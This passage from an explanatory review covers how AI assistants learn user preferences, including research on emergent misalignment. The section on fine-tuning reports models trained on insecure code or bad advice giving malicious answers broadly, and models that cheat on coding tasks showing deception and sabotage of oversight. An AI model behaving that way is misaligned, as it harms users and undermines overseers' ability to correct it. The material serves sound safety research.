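Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall. All the models improved greatly when they saw only the relevant conversations, so much of the difficulty lies in finding those conversations. Kim and colleagues also read 50 of the worst answers from each of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1 had taken a preference from an unrelated context in 86% of these answers. Llama made this mistake in 40% of its sampled answers, and in another 50% it barely used the history and inferred whatever the request or common sense suggested. A low score can therefore mean that a model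 applied a preference too broadly or that it didn't apply it at all.

A third of the histories also include the opposite preference in another context. This should help a Bayesian learner, because the conversation about Dr. Park rules out "always wants classical methods". But eight of the ten models did slightly worse on these histories than on those without a conflict. Most models did better when the user's preference had changed over time. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models relying on the most recent conversations, which are usually the relevant ones after a change.

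As in the Deep Value Benchmark, the models had more trouble inferring a preference than applying it. When Kim and colleagues told the models the true preference, their responses scored between 7.4 and 9.7 out of 10 for satisfying it, compared with 4.8 to 7.7 when the models had to infer it. The users in Kim and colleagues' benchmark are invented and have unusually specific tastes, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The paper reports no human scores, so it is unclear how well a person would do with the same eight conversations.

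### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

Many assistants now store a user's preferences and add them to every new conversation. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such an assistant writes to someone else on the user's behalf. It combines ten user profiles, each with five preferences among about 150 facts, with 39 formal tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan. A preference for bold type may suit a letter to a tax official, but a preference for jokes doesn't. Three annotators judged which preferences suited each task, and the benchmark keeps only the cases where all three agreed. On average, about three of the five preferences don't belong in a given message.

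The table shows how often four recent models applied preferences that didn't suit the task and ones that did. For the last two columns, the prompt also included an instruction to apply only the suitable ones.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with the instruction | Suitable, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
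| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that language models treat preferences as rules that hold everywhere. In their study, a model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten models tested could list every stored preference correctly, so faulty recall doesn't explain the greeting.

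With the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate fell from 86% to 13%, while it applied only slightly fewer of the suitable preferences. The model must already have been able to recognize, in most cases, that a joke doesn't belong in a loan application, but by default it didn't check whether a stored preference suited the situation. DeepSeek V3.2 improved much less, so this explanation fits it less well.

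Yoon and colleagues also write that models which apply more of the suitable preferences misapply more of the others. That pattern is weak among the better models. Six of the ten models applied between 86% and 89% of the suitable preferences, but their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. Letting a model reason before it answered made it apply more preferences of both kinds. With the added instruction, however, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did better on both measures than the non-reasoning version.

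Assistants may apply preferences too widely partly because of how they store them. A note that the user likes humour, for example, doesn't record whether every joke came up in a casual chat, which would be a reason to keep humour out of a loan application. In CUPID, replacing the conversations with summaries raised the score of Mistral 7B, the smallest model, by 13 points but slightly lowered the scores of the reasoning models.

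### New facts learned by fine-tuning

When a model learns by fine-tuning instead of from its prompt, it may generalize little beyond the training examples. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught 72 people and three language models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by how well they play chess. Learners judged statements such as "Einstein is better than Lincoln at chess" as true or false and saw the right answer each time. The statements compared only neighbours in the ranking and always named the two people in the same order.

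The test then included reversed statements, such as "Lincoln is worse than Einstein", and comparisons between people further apart in the ranking. The researchers used one kind of ranking that placed Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and another that placed Presley above Einstein.

| Learner | Test accuracy, Einstein above Presley | Test accuracy, Presley above Einstein |
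|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned models | 79% | 73% |

The fine-tuned models' results are worse than they look, because 8 of the 40 test statements came from the training material and the models got essentially all of those right. On the 32 new statements, their accuracy works out to about 73% and 66%, against 50% for guessing. On reversed statements, they did no better than chance. The same models did better when the training statements were in the prompt, but not as well as people.

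The comparison somewhat favours people, because Han and McClelland left out the 18 participants who hadn't learned the original statements well enough. But memory can't explain the gap, since the fine-tuned models recalled the training statements perfectly. Most of the remaining participants reported keeping the whole ranking in mind during the test, and they scored about 10 percentage points higher than those who relied on separate statements. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the complete ranking in its prompt, it answered every question correctly.

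Sampling assumptions play no part in this task, because the new statements follow logically from the old ones. Someone who thinks in terms of possible rankings can infer the reversed statements without further examples. The fine-tuned models behaved more as if they had learned a set of sentences than a ranking, which is similar to the poor extrapolation of language models in the number game.

### Narrow training with broad effects

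Fine-tuning can also generalize much too broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered ones. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared.

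Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found similar shifts after training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields didn't cause them. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, also produced broad misalignment when the score rewarded wrong answers. The shift was easy to undo: training on 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse it in a model trained on insecure code.

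Not every bad habit spreads in this way. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict that a bad habit could lead to broad misalignment.

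### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

An earlier post on the same research, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes an attempt to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. The researchers then mixed in good advice from other fields. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad, and with less bad advice than that, it learned neither the narrow behavior nor the broad one well.

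They succeeded by adding a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. But when they removed the penalty and continued training, the model returned to the broad solution. The broad solution fit the training answers better than the narrow one, with a smaller change to the weights, and it lost less accuracy when the researchers added random noise.

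In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. None of the schedules they tried produced a model that fit the data equally well and was clearly better behaved.

Both solutions give bad medical advice, so it seems odd that the broad one fits the medical data better. One explanation from the discussion below the post is that a narrow model first has to recognize a question as medical, and it fits the data much worse if it sometimes fails. Suppose a broad model gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9. A narrow model does the same, except that it fails to recognize 2 of every 100 medical questions as medical and gives the bad answers to those questions a probability of 0.01. Together, the 100 bad answers are then 90<sup>2</sup>, or 8,100, times as probable under the broad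 model.

A sceptic in the same discussion points out that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful questions as medical. Since the training data contain only medical questions, training would not penalize them for erring in that direction. Another commenter suggests that a new personality is easier to learn than a conditional rule.

### Does this contradict the size principle?

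The broad shifts seem to contradict the size principle. If medicine makes up a tenth of what users ask about, and the examples come from everything the true rule covers, each medical example favours "bad advice about medicine" over "bad advice about everything" by 10 to 1, and ten examples favour it by 10 billion to 1. No reasonable prior for the broad rule could outweigh 6,000 examples, so a strong prior can't be the whole explanation.

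The other part of the explanation is what fine-tuning measures. Developers usually score the model on its answers and not on the users' questions, as Zhang and colleagues did. For questions q and answers a in the training data D, the corresponding odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{narrow} \mid D)}{P(\text{broad} \mid D)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(a_i \mid q_i, \text{narrow})}{P(a_i \mid q_i, \text{broad})} \times \frac{P(\text{narrow})}{P(\text{broad})}$$

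The formula takes the questions as given, so the fact that they are all medical doesn't affect the odds. If both rules predict the answers equally well, the odds stay at their prior value, as they did for the assistant on the office computer. Fine-tuning works like weak sampling in how the situations are chosen, so the size principle doesn't apply to that choice.

Pretraining is different because the model learns to predict all of the text, including the questions. One could test this account by training a model to predict the questions during fine-tuning too. The broad shift might then shrink, although the model could also learn to expect medical questions without connecting this to how it answers them.

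If the data fit both rules equally well, models must end up with the broad one because of their prior. Researchers disagree about whether this prior is an expectation about what kinds of people exist, or whether the breadth is only a side effect of how training changes the weights. Nadaf calls the first view the inference account and the second the accumulation account.

### The case for a prior over characters

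*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the inference account in detail. A language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and it infers from later training which of them the assistant is. Examples of the assistant writing insecure code for someone who didn't ask for it are evidence of a malicious or careless character, and such characters usually behave badly in other ways too. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise interprets emergent misalignment as a change in general dispositions rather than an accumulation of separate errors.

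On this account, a character who gives harmful medical advice but is otherwise kind and honest has a low prior, because few characters in the training text are like that. The account also explains why the reason for an answer matters. Marks and colleagues report that the broad shift disappears when the user asks for insecure code, since a helpful assistant would then write it too. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic removed a broad shift by giving a model documents that broke the association between cheating on tasks and being bad.

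Some of the clearest evidence comes from an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were first trained on documents that explained certain tastes in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these tastes by a concern for affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same statements of these tastes. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

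The cheese statements were identical, so the difference in what the models carried over must come from the earlier documents. Those documents had a smaller effect without the cheese training. The experiment shows that changing a model's prior can change which value it infers from the same preferences, and so where it applies that value. It doesn't show that the prior takes the form of a character, because the documents directly stated the connection between cheese and the wider value.

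Other researchers have looked for representations of characters in the models' activations. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Nadaf found a related set of patterns in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He compared how the model processed the same text when the prompt described the speaker as reckless or as cautious.

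When Nadaf blocked these patterns throughout fine-tuning, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the patterns to the original model produced such answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. The experiment therefore can't show whether the patterns cause narrow training to affect answers on other topics, or whether the model needs them to give bad advice at all.

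### The case for a side effect of training

On the accumulation account, training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect unrelated behaviour. If so, harmless data should also cause some misalignment, and there are signs that it does. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers made the models more misaligned, but even the highest-rated ones caused some misalignment. People who write popular chemistry answers aren't obviously malicious, so a prior over characters doesn't readily explain why training on their answers had this effect.

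Nadaf also couldn't reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material, at least in the model's written answers. Models trained on the insecure version gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version. The expected difference appeared in the direction of the first training step, but it was small. These results come from one fairly small model, which limits how much they count against the original finding.

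The two accounts predict opposite effects from spreading the same amount of bad advice over more subjects. If the model infers a character, bad advice on four subjects should be better evidence of a generally bad adviser, much as three different breeds are better evidence that "fep" means "dog". If the broad generalisation is a side effect, spreading the data should weaken it. Nadaf found that spreading the data slightly increased the probability the model assigned to misaligned answers. The rate of misaligned answers was 27% with four subjects and 15% on average with one, but this difference could have been due to chance, and one pair of subjects reached 41%. These results weakly favour the inference account.

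The fine-tuned models don't behave with the fair degree of consistency that a single bad character should show. Zhang and colleagues found that average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 across questions. The model's activations for a question, recorded before the harmful training, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in these scores. Marks and colleagues don't specify how coherent the new character should be, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out, so an uneven shift is hard to count for or against their account.

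In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the relevant patterns to stories about villains and domination in the original training text. Fine-tuning on those stories didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. This is consistent with the inference account, because an answer in the assistant's voice reveals much more about the assistant's character than a story about a villain does.

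*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that models trained to play a character barely change what they internally treat as true, and generalize weakly. Emergent misalignment changes what models internally treat as true far beyond the subject of the training data. If misaligned models are playing a character, they do so differently from models that have learned a role.

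*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that much of the disagreement over whether harmless data prevent emergent misalignment comes from how it is tested, because longer test questions substantially change the measured rate.

Both accounts may be partly right. The effects of context and of earlier documents are hard to explain unless the model makes some inference about why the assistant answers as it does. But the unevenness and the influence of harmless data suggest that fine-tuning only approximates this inference. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it too strong to say that fine-tuning simply updates a model's beliefs about who is speaking.

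This would also fit with the chess study. The model can already represent a general disposition, so training only has to strengthen it. But the model has to build a new ranking of five people from separate statements, and fine-tuning seems bad at that. A model fine-tuned on one user's taste for blunt code reviews might therefore become blunt in condolence letters. Yet if it learned from a single sentence that the user likes Thai food better than Italian, it might not be able to say which of the two the user likes less.

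## What a wrong sampling assumption does to value learning

Suppose a user likes either a narrow category of 10 items or a broad one of 50 that contains it. An assistant starts with a prior of 0.1 for the narrow category, and the user then gives three examples that all belong to it. If the assistant assumes strong sampling, each example favours the narrow category by 50/10, or 5 to 1. The odds after three examples are

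$$\left(\frac{50}{10}\right)^{3} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 13.9$$

so the narrow category has a probability of 0.93. If the assistant assumes weak sampling, the probability stays at 0.1. The two assumptions lead to opposite predictions about the other 40 items. The probability that the user likes any one of them is 0.07 under strong sampling and 0.9 under weak sampling.

Now suppose the user had encountered only the 10 items in the narrow category, like someone new to a city who has eaten on only one street. All three examples would then come from that category even if the user would like all 50 items, so they are no evidence that the user likes only those 10. The strong-sampling learner treats them as evidence anyway and becomes wrongly confident.

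If the user picked the examples to illustrate a taste, the weak-sampling learner ignores the evidence in that choice. Even the strong-sampling learner underestimates it, because someone illustrating the broad category would almost certainly include one of the other 40 items. The teaching model by Shafto and colleagues gives the narrow category a probability of 0.995 when the teacher expects a strong-sampling learner.

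| How the user came up with the examples | Correct probability of the narrow category | Strong-sampling learner | Weak-sampling learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random from everything they like | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Picked to illustrate a taste | 0.995 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Had only ever met those 10 items | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

### A small doubt about the user's experience

An assistant seldom knows which of these cases applies, but it can average over them. Let e be the probability that the user had only ever met those 10 items, and suppose that otherwise the user picked at random from everything they like. If the narrow category is right, each example has a probability of 1/10 either way. If the broad category is right, it has a probability of 1/50 for a user with wide experience and 1/10 for one with limited experience. After n examples, the odds are

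$$\frac{P(\text{narrow} \mid X)}{P(\text{broad} \mid X)} = \frac{1}{(1-e)\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^{n} + e} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9}$$

| Probability e of limited experience | Narrow category after three examples | Highest value that more examples can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | approaches 1 |
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A 10% doubt lowers the probability from 0.93 to 0.51, and more examples can't raise it above 0.53. In the model by Navarro and colleagues, each example has its own chance of being informative, so enough examples eventually settle the question. Here, a single fact about the user's past affects every example, so the assistant needs a different kind of evidence, such as learning that the user has tried some of the other 40 items.

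Researchers call this problem choice set misspecification, because the learner is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies it. According to a summary in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the effects can be catastrophic.

The strong-sampling learner's mistake can also go unnoticed. It predicts that the user dislikes the other 40 items, so it never suggests one and the user never gets to accept one. If it also counts each accepted suggestion as another freely chosen favourite, two accepted suggestions raise the odds from 14:1 to 347:1. A weak-sampling learner will soon suggest one of the 40, and a single "no" can reveal its mistake. This is an advantage when a bad suggestion does little harm, but not when the first mistake does serious damage.

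### Permitted acts and forbidden acts

Narrow generalization has different consequences for examples of permitted acts than for examples of forbidden ones. Suppose the 50 items are things an assistant could do, and the user has approved three. An assistant that infers the narrow category treats the 40 items outside it as unapproved, so it asks first or does nothing. If the true permission is broad, the user loses time. If the user has instead forbidden those three, the same inference places the 40 items outside the ban. An assistant told never to forward a payslip, a tax form or a bank statement might infer that the ban covers only financial documents, and then forward a medical letter.

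People do generalize narrowly from both permissions and prohibitions. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about mice on a farm with four barns. Half read that mice are allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.93 after the permissions and 5.74 after the prohibitions, which replicates an earlier result by Nichols and Gaus.

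The theory of pedagogical sampling explains both answers. A knowledgeable teacher who wanted to allow every barn, or to forbid every barn, would not have named only two. But the rule book in the story has just two rules, so people can tell that the list is complete. A developer's list of forbidden acts is rarely complete. It often comes from things that have already gone wrong, so the developer is in the same position as the user who had only ever encountered 10 items.

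Stegall and colleagues tested people, not AI systems. The theory suggests that narrow generalization would make an AI system cautious when it learns from permissions and leave gaps when it learns from prohibitions, but this also depends on how the system handles acts that no rule covers. A system that asks before doing anything unlisted would avoid trouble in both cases, but it would ask many questions.

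Giving more weight to serious mistakes helps only when there are few examples. Suppose doing a forbidden act is 100 times as bad as needlessly avoiding an allowed one. The system should then avoid any act with more than about a 1% chance of being forbidden. After three examples of forbidden acts, a strong-sampling learner gives the other 40 acts a 6.7% chance of being forbidden, so it avoids them. After five examples the chance is 0.3%, and it goes ahead. If the examples came from limited experience, the correct figure is still 90%, so the two extra examples have made the system less safe, even though the developer presumably added them as a precaution.

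People can also infer that an action is not required because it is missing from a list of duties. When another 40 adults read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns, they rated how obligatory it was to visit the green barn at an average of 1.32 out of 6. An assistant that generalizes the same way from a few required warnings might leave out one that nobody thought to list.

### When the user is teaching

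In much of the research on value learning, the AI system watches a person do a task and assumes the person is simply doing it well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that doing a task well is often a poor way to teach it. Someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot never shows it where the spare coffee is. The paper instead describes value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

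In their example, the human and the robot make office supplies. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00 in total, the robot infers that the human values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second. By the same calculation, making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, while an expert would do so only at exactly 0.5.

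Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person guiding a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. A simulated expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A simulated teacher visited more than one good area, and the robot did better afterwards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a related cooking game in which the human sometimes waits, because picking any ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot than waiting would.

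Real people teach in similar ways. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues had people move across a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some people only had to reach the goal. Others knew that a second person would watch their path and then have to cross a different grid. These demonstrators took detours over the safe colours and sometimes went in loops. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the first group. A standard learning algorithm that had no model of teaching inferred the values of the tiles more accurately from the demonstrators' paths than from the first group's.

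An assistant that assumed efficient behaviour might misread the loops as fondness for certain tiles or as carelessness. In this experiment, the benefit of seeing more tiles outweighed any harm from such misreading.

### Mistaking an ordinary choice for a lesson

A robot that expects to be taught can learn more from a teacher, but it can also read too much into the actions of someone who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and needs to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who isn't teaching picks the pavement half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

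The robot sees a person walk on the pavement. If it starts with even odds and takes the behaviour literally, it concludes there is a one in three chance that walking on the grass is allowed. If it assumes the person is teaching, it concludes that the grass is certainly forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. That conclusion has no basis if the person was just walking home.

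Here the mistake makes the robot too cautious, but it could also make a robot reckless. A robot that wrongly expects its owner to point out every hazard will treat a loose cable as safe if nobody mentions it.

Milli and Dragan prove that misreading ordinary behaviour as teaching is never less costly than misreading teaching as ordinary behaviour. Write U(human, robot) for the payoff that the two share. A literal robot is the best possible partner for a human who isn't teaching, and a pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for one who is. The proof then needs only one line:

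$$U(\text{teaching, literal}) \ge U(\text{ordinary, literal}) \ge U(\text{ordinary, pedagogic})$$

The first inequality holds because teaching, by definition, does not lower the payoff with a literal robot. The second holds because no robot does better with an ordinary human than the literal one. A designer who wants to limit the damage in the worse of the two cases should therefore choose the literal robot. A pedagogic robot can outperform a literal one with users who are teaching, so the proof doesn't establish which robot does better on average when most users teach.

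Even that advantage disappeared when Milli and Dragan tested both robots on real people's tile paths from Ho and colleagues. The pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this 70% share, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in this simulation, so people must also depart from the teaching model in ways that nobody has identified.

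Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want. Their proof uses a small dataset in which two goals sometimes lead to the same behaviour. The second goal is twice as common as the first, but the robot's prior treats them as equally common. When the robot sees this behaviour, the more accurate model leaves it undecided between the goals, while the less accurate model favours the second, which is more often right. The less accurate model does better only because its error offsets the error in the prior, and with the correct prior the more accurate model does better. A developer who corrects an assistant's model of its users without checking the assistant's prior could therefore make its inferences worse.

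These results compare a literal reading with a pedagogic one. When a user names favourites, the literal reading is strong sampling, so the results don't support weak sampling. In the example with 10 and 50 items, the pedagogic learner ends with odds of 205 to 1 for the narrow category, and the strong-sampling learner ends with 14 to 1. If the user was just naming places they like, the pedagogic learner's odds are about 15 times too high.

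Recent work gives reasons to expect this kind of mistake from AI assistants. According to *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026), users often assume that a fluent assistant can work out goals they haven't stated, so they give it poorly specified problems. An assistant that treated every omission as deliberate would misread these users. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers users' motivations from their everyday activity, and reports that the system tends to overinterpret what they do. The paper suggests having the system estimate its uncertainty or decline to interpret some behaviour, but notes that doing this reliably is still an open problem.

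### Users who give in, forget or are still exploring

A user may also choose something they would rather not have chosen. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that treats every departure from the person's preferences as random error will conclude that this person prefers smoking to quitting.

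Their model includes two sources of error, false beliefs and temptation. It represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d days away keeps only a fraction of its value, such as 1/(1 + d). With this discount, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. When both payments are a month away, the same person prefers to wait, because $100 after 30 days is worth 3.2 and $110 after 31 days is worth 3.4. Someone who discounts this way may set out for a vegetarian café but stop at a donut shop on the way.

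In one test, a person ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoided the donut shop. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model by Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, since the detour makes sense as a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café. The reported margin is 7 percentage points, so the true split could be even, but far fewer people would have chosen the café if they had simply counted visits.

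*More Than Irrational* (2025) applies the same idea to memory. It proposes an assistant that estimates how much a user can remember and what the user therefore believes, instead of treating the user as irrational. Someone who buys milk despite having a full carton at home may just have forgotten about it. The assistant has to know the true state of the world to make this inference, which is easier in a simulation than in a real home.

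Other users don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who tries many genres of film before settling on thrillers. It analyses two kinds of user mathematically. The first kind makes fewer bad choices over time, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An assistant can do well for this user by recommending whatever the user chose last, because its total loss is then at most one unit more than the user's.

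But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much this user likes everything else. Once the user watches only thrillers, their choices don't show whether comedies are a close second or a distant last. An assistant can't rely on those choices to decide what to suggest when no thriller is available.

The second kind of user settles into the softmax choice rule and still picks less preferred films now and then. An assistant with the correct β can learn how much the user likes each film from how often they choose it, so some randomness in the choices is useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found something similar in simulations, where the robot did best when it modelled the human as moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and if it assumed perfection, many different preferences predicted the same path.

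### How small an error is enough

The standard models of choice are simple and never exactly right, so it matters how much their errors affect the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred preferences.

How much misspecification a learner can tolerate depends on how it assumes people choose. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learner that assumes perfect choices can't tolerate any, while one that assumes softmax choices can tolerate several kinds. But no standard model can tolerate even a slight error about how people discount the future or what their actions lead to, or even an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour.

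Under the softmax rule, a small change in how often a user picks an option can reverse the inferred preference. If a user picks A over B 50.1% of the time, the rule implies that they prefer A, and at 49.9% it implies that they prefer B. Inferring the wrong preference hardly matters if the user is careful and has almost no preference. But a careless user with strong preferences can produce the same percentages, and then the mistake matters more.

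These worst-case results show that a small error can be disastrous, but not how often it is. Such a reversal is much harder to produce when a user picks A 90% of the time. Yet reward learning from human feedback still typically assumes an optimal or noisily optimal teacher, as *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes.

### Can behaviour alone reveal what people want?

One might hope that an assistant could learn the user's preferences and the user's mistakes together if it saw enough behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function R, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π. Its likelihood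 for a given reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The observer therefore needs a prior over planners to calculate the likelihood. The average over users with limited and wide experience had the same form, with experience in place of the planner.

Any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner, which is a way of turning preferences into choices. Someone who always orders tea and never coffee may love tea and choose well, hate tea and reliably choose what they like least, or want nothing and order tea by habit. All three explanations fit perfectly. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

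Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't reliably distinguish their values from the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and just behaves this way requires little more than a program for the behaviour itself, so it is close to the simplest possible. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want, adds only a few instructions.

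Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. One objection is that the simplest program that produces human behaviour might itself contain something like wants and plans. Another is that the argument would also seem to apply to physics, where "everything happens as it happens" could replace any law of nature, yet scientists do well with simple theories. But unlike a physicist who only wants to predict events, an assistant has to divide the explanation into two parts, because it should help with what the person wants and not with the person's mistakes. These objections also don't address the problem of reversed values.

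People nevertheless infer one another's preferences all the time, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. Observed behaviour alone could not supply these assumptions, however much of it there was, but an assistant that started with them as human-like priors might be able to infer the rest.

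One candidate assumption is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes it as a starting point for models of human decisions. It would rule out the person who hates tea but always orders it, because choosing consistently against one's own wishes takes as much effort as choosing well. Armstrong and Mindermann, however, expect it to be extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also object that explaining biases as good solutions to problems our ancestors faced assumes that people want what evolution favoured.

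People's assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A developer would have to decide whose assumptions to use, and perhaps whether to use the ones a person holds before or after hearing such an argument.

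Language models may already have learned many of these assumptions, since people constantly explain one another's choices in the models' training text. But a model that has learned an assumption may still weight it differently than people do, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it read Fred's $51 laptop price literally.

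## Ways to learn more from little feedback

A user who has named three favourite restaurants is unlikely to name thirty, so researchers have looked for other ways to learn what the user likes. They train the assistant on data from many other users first, infer preferences with a calculation whose assumptions a designer controls, let the assistant ask a question, or show the user what the assistant has concluded and invite corrections.

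### Training on many users first

Developers usually pool people's preferences when they train a model, so uncommon tastes have little influence. *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each user as a separate small learning task. Its training data are pairs of answers to everyday questions, labeled with who judged each pair and which answer that person preferred.

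In each round of training, FSPO puts four or eight of one user's judged pairs in the prompt and holds back another pair from the same user. It then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write the preferred answer from the held-back pair, given this prompt, and less likely to write the other. The next round uses a different user. After training, a new user judges only a few pairs, which go into the prompt, and the weights don't change. In Bayesian terms, the model has learned a prior over users. Bayesian teaching also trained on many simulated users, but its target was a Bayesian assistant's guesses, whereas FSPO learns directly from what users preferred.

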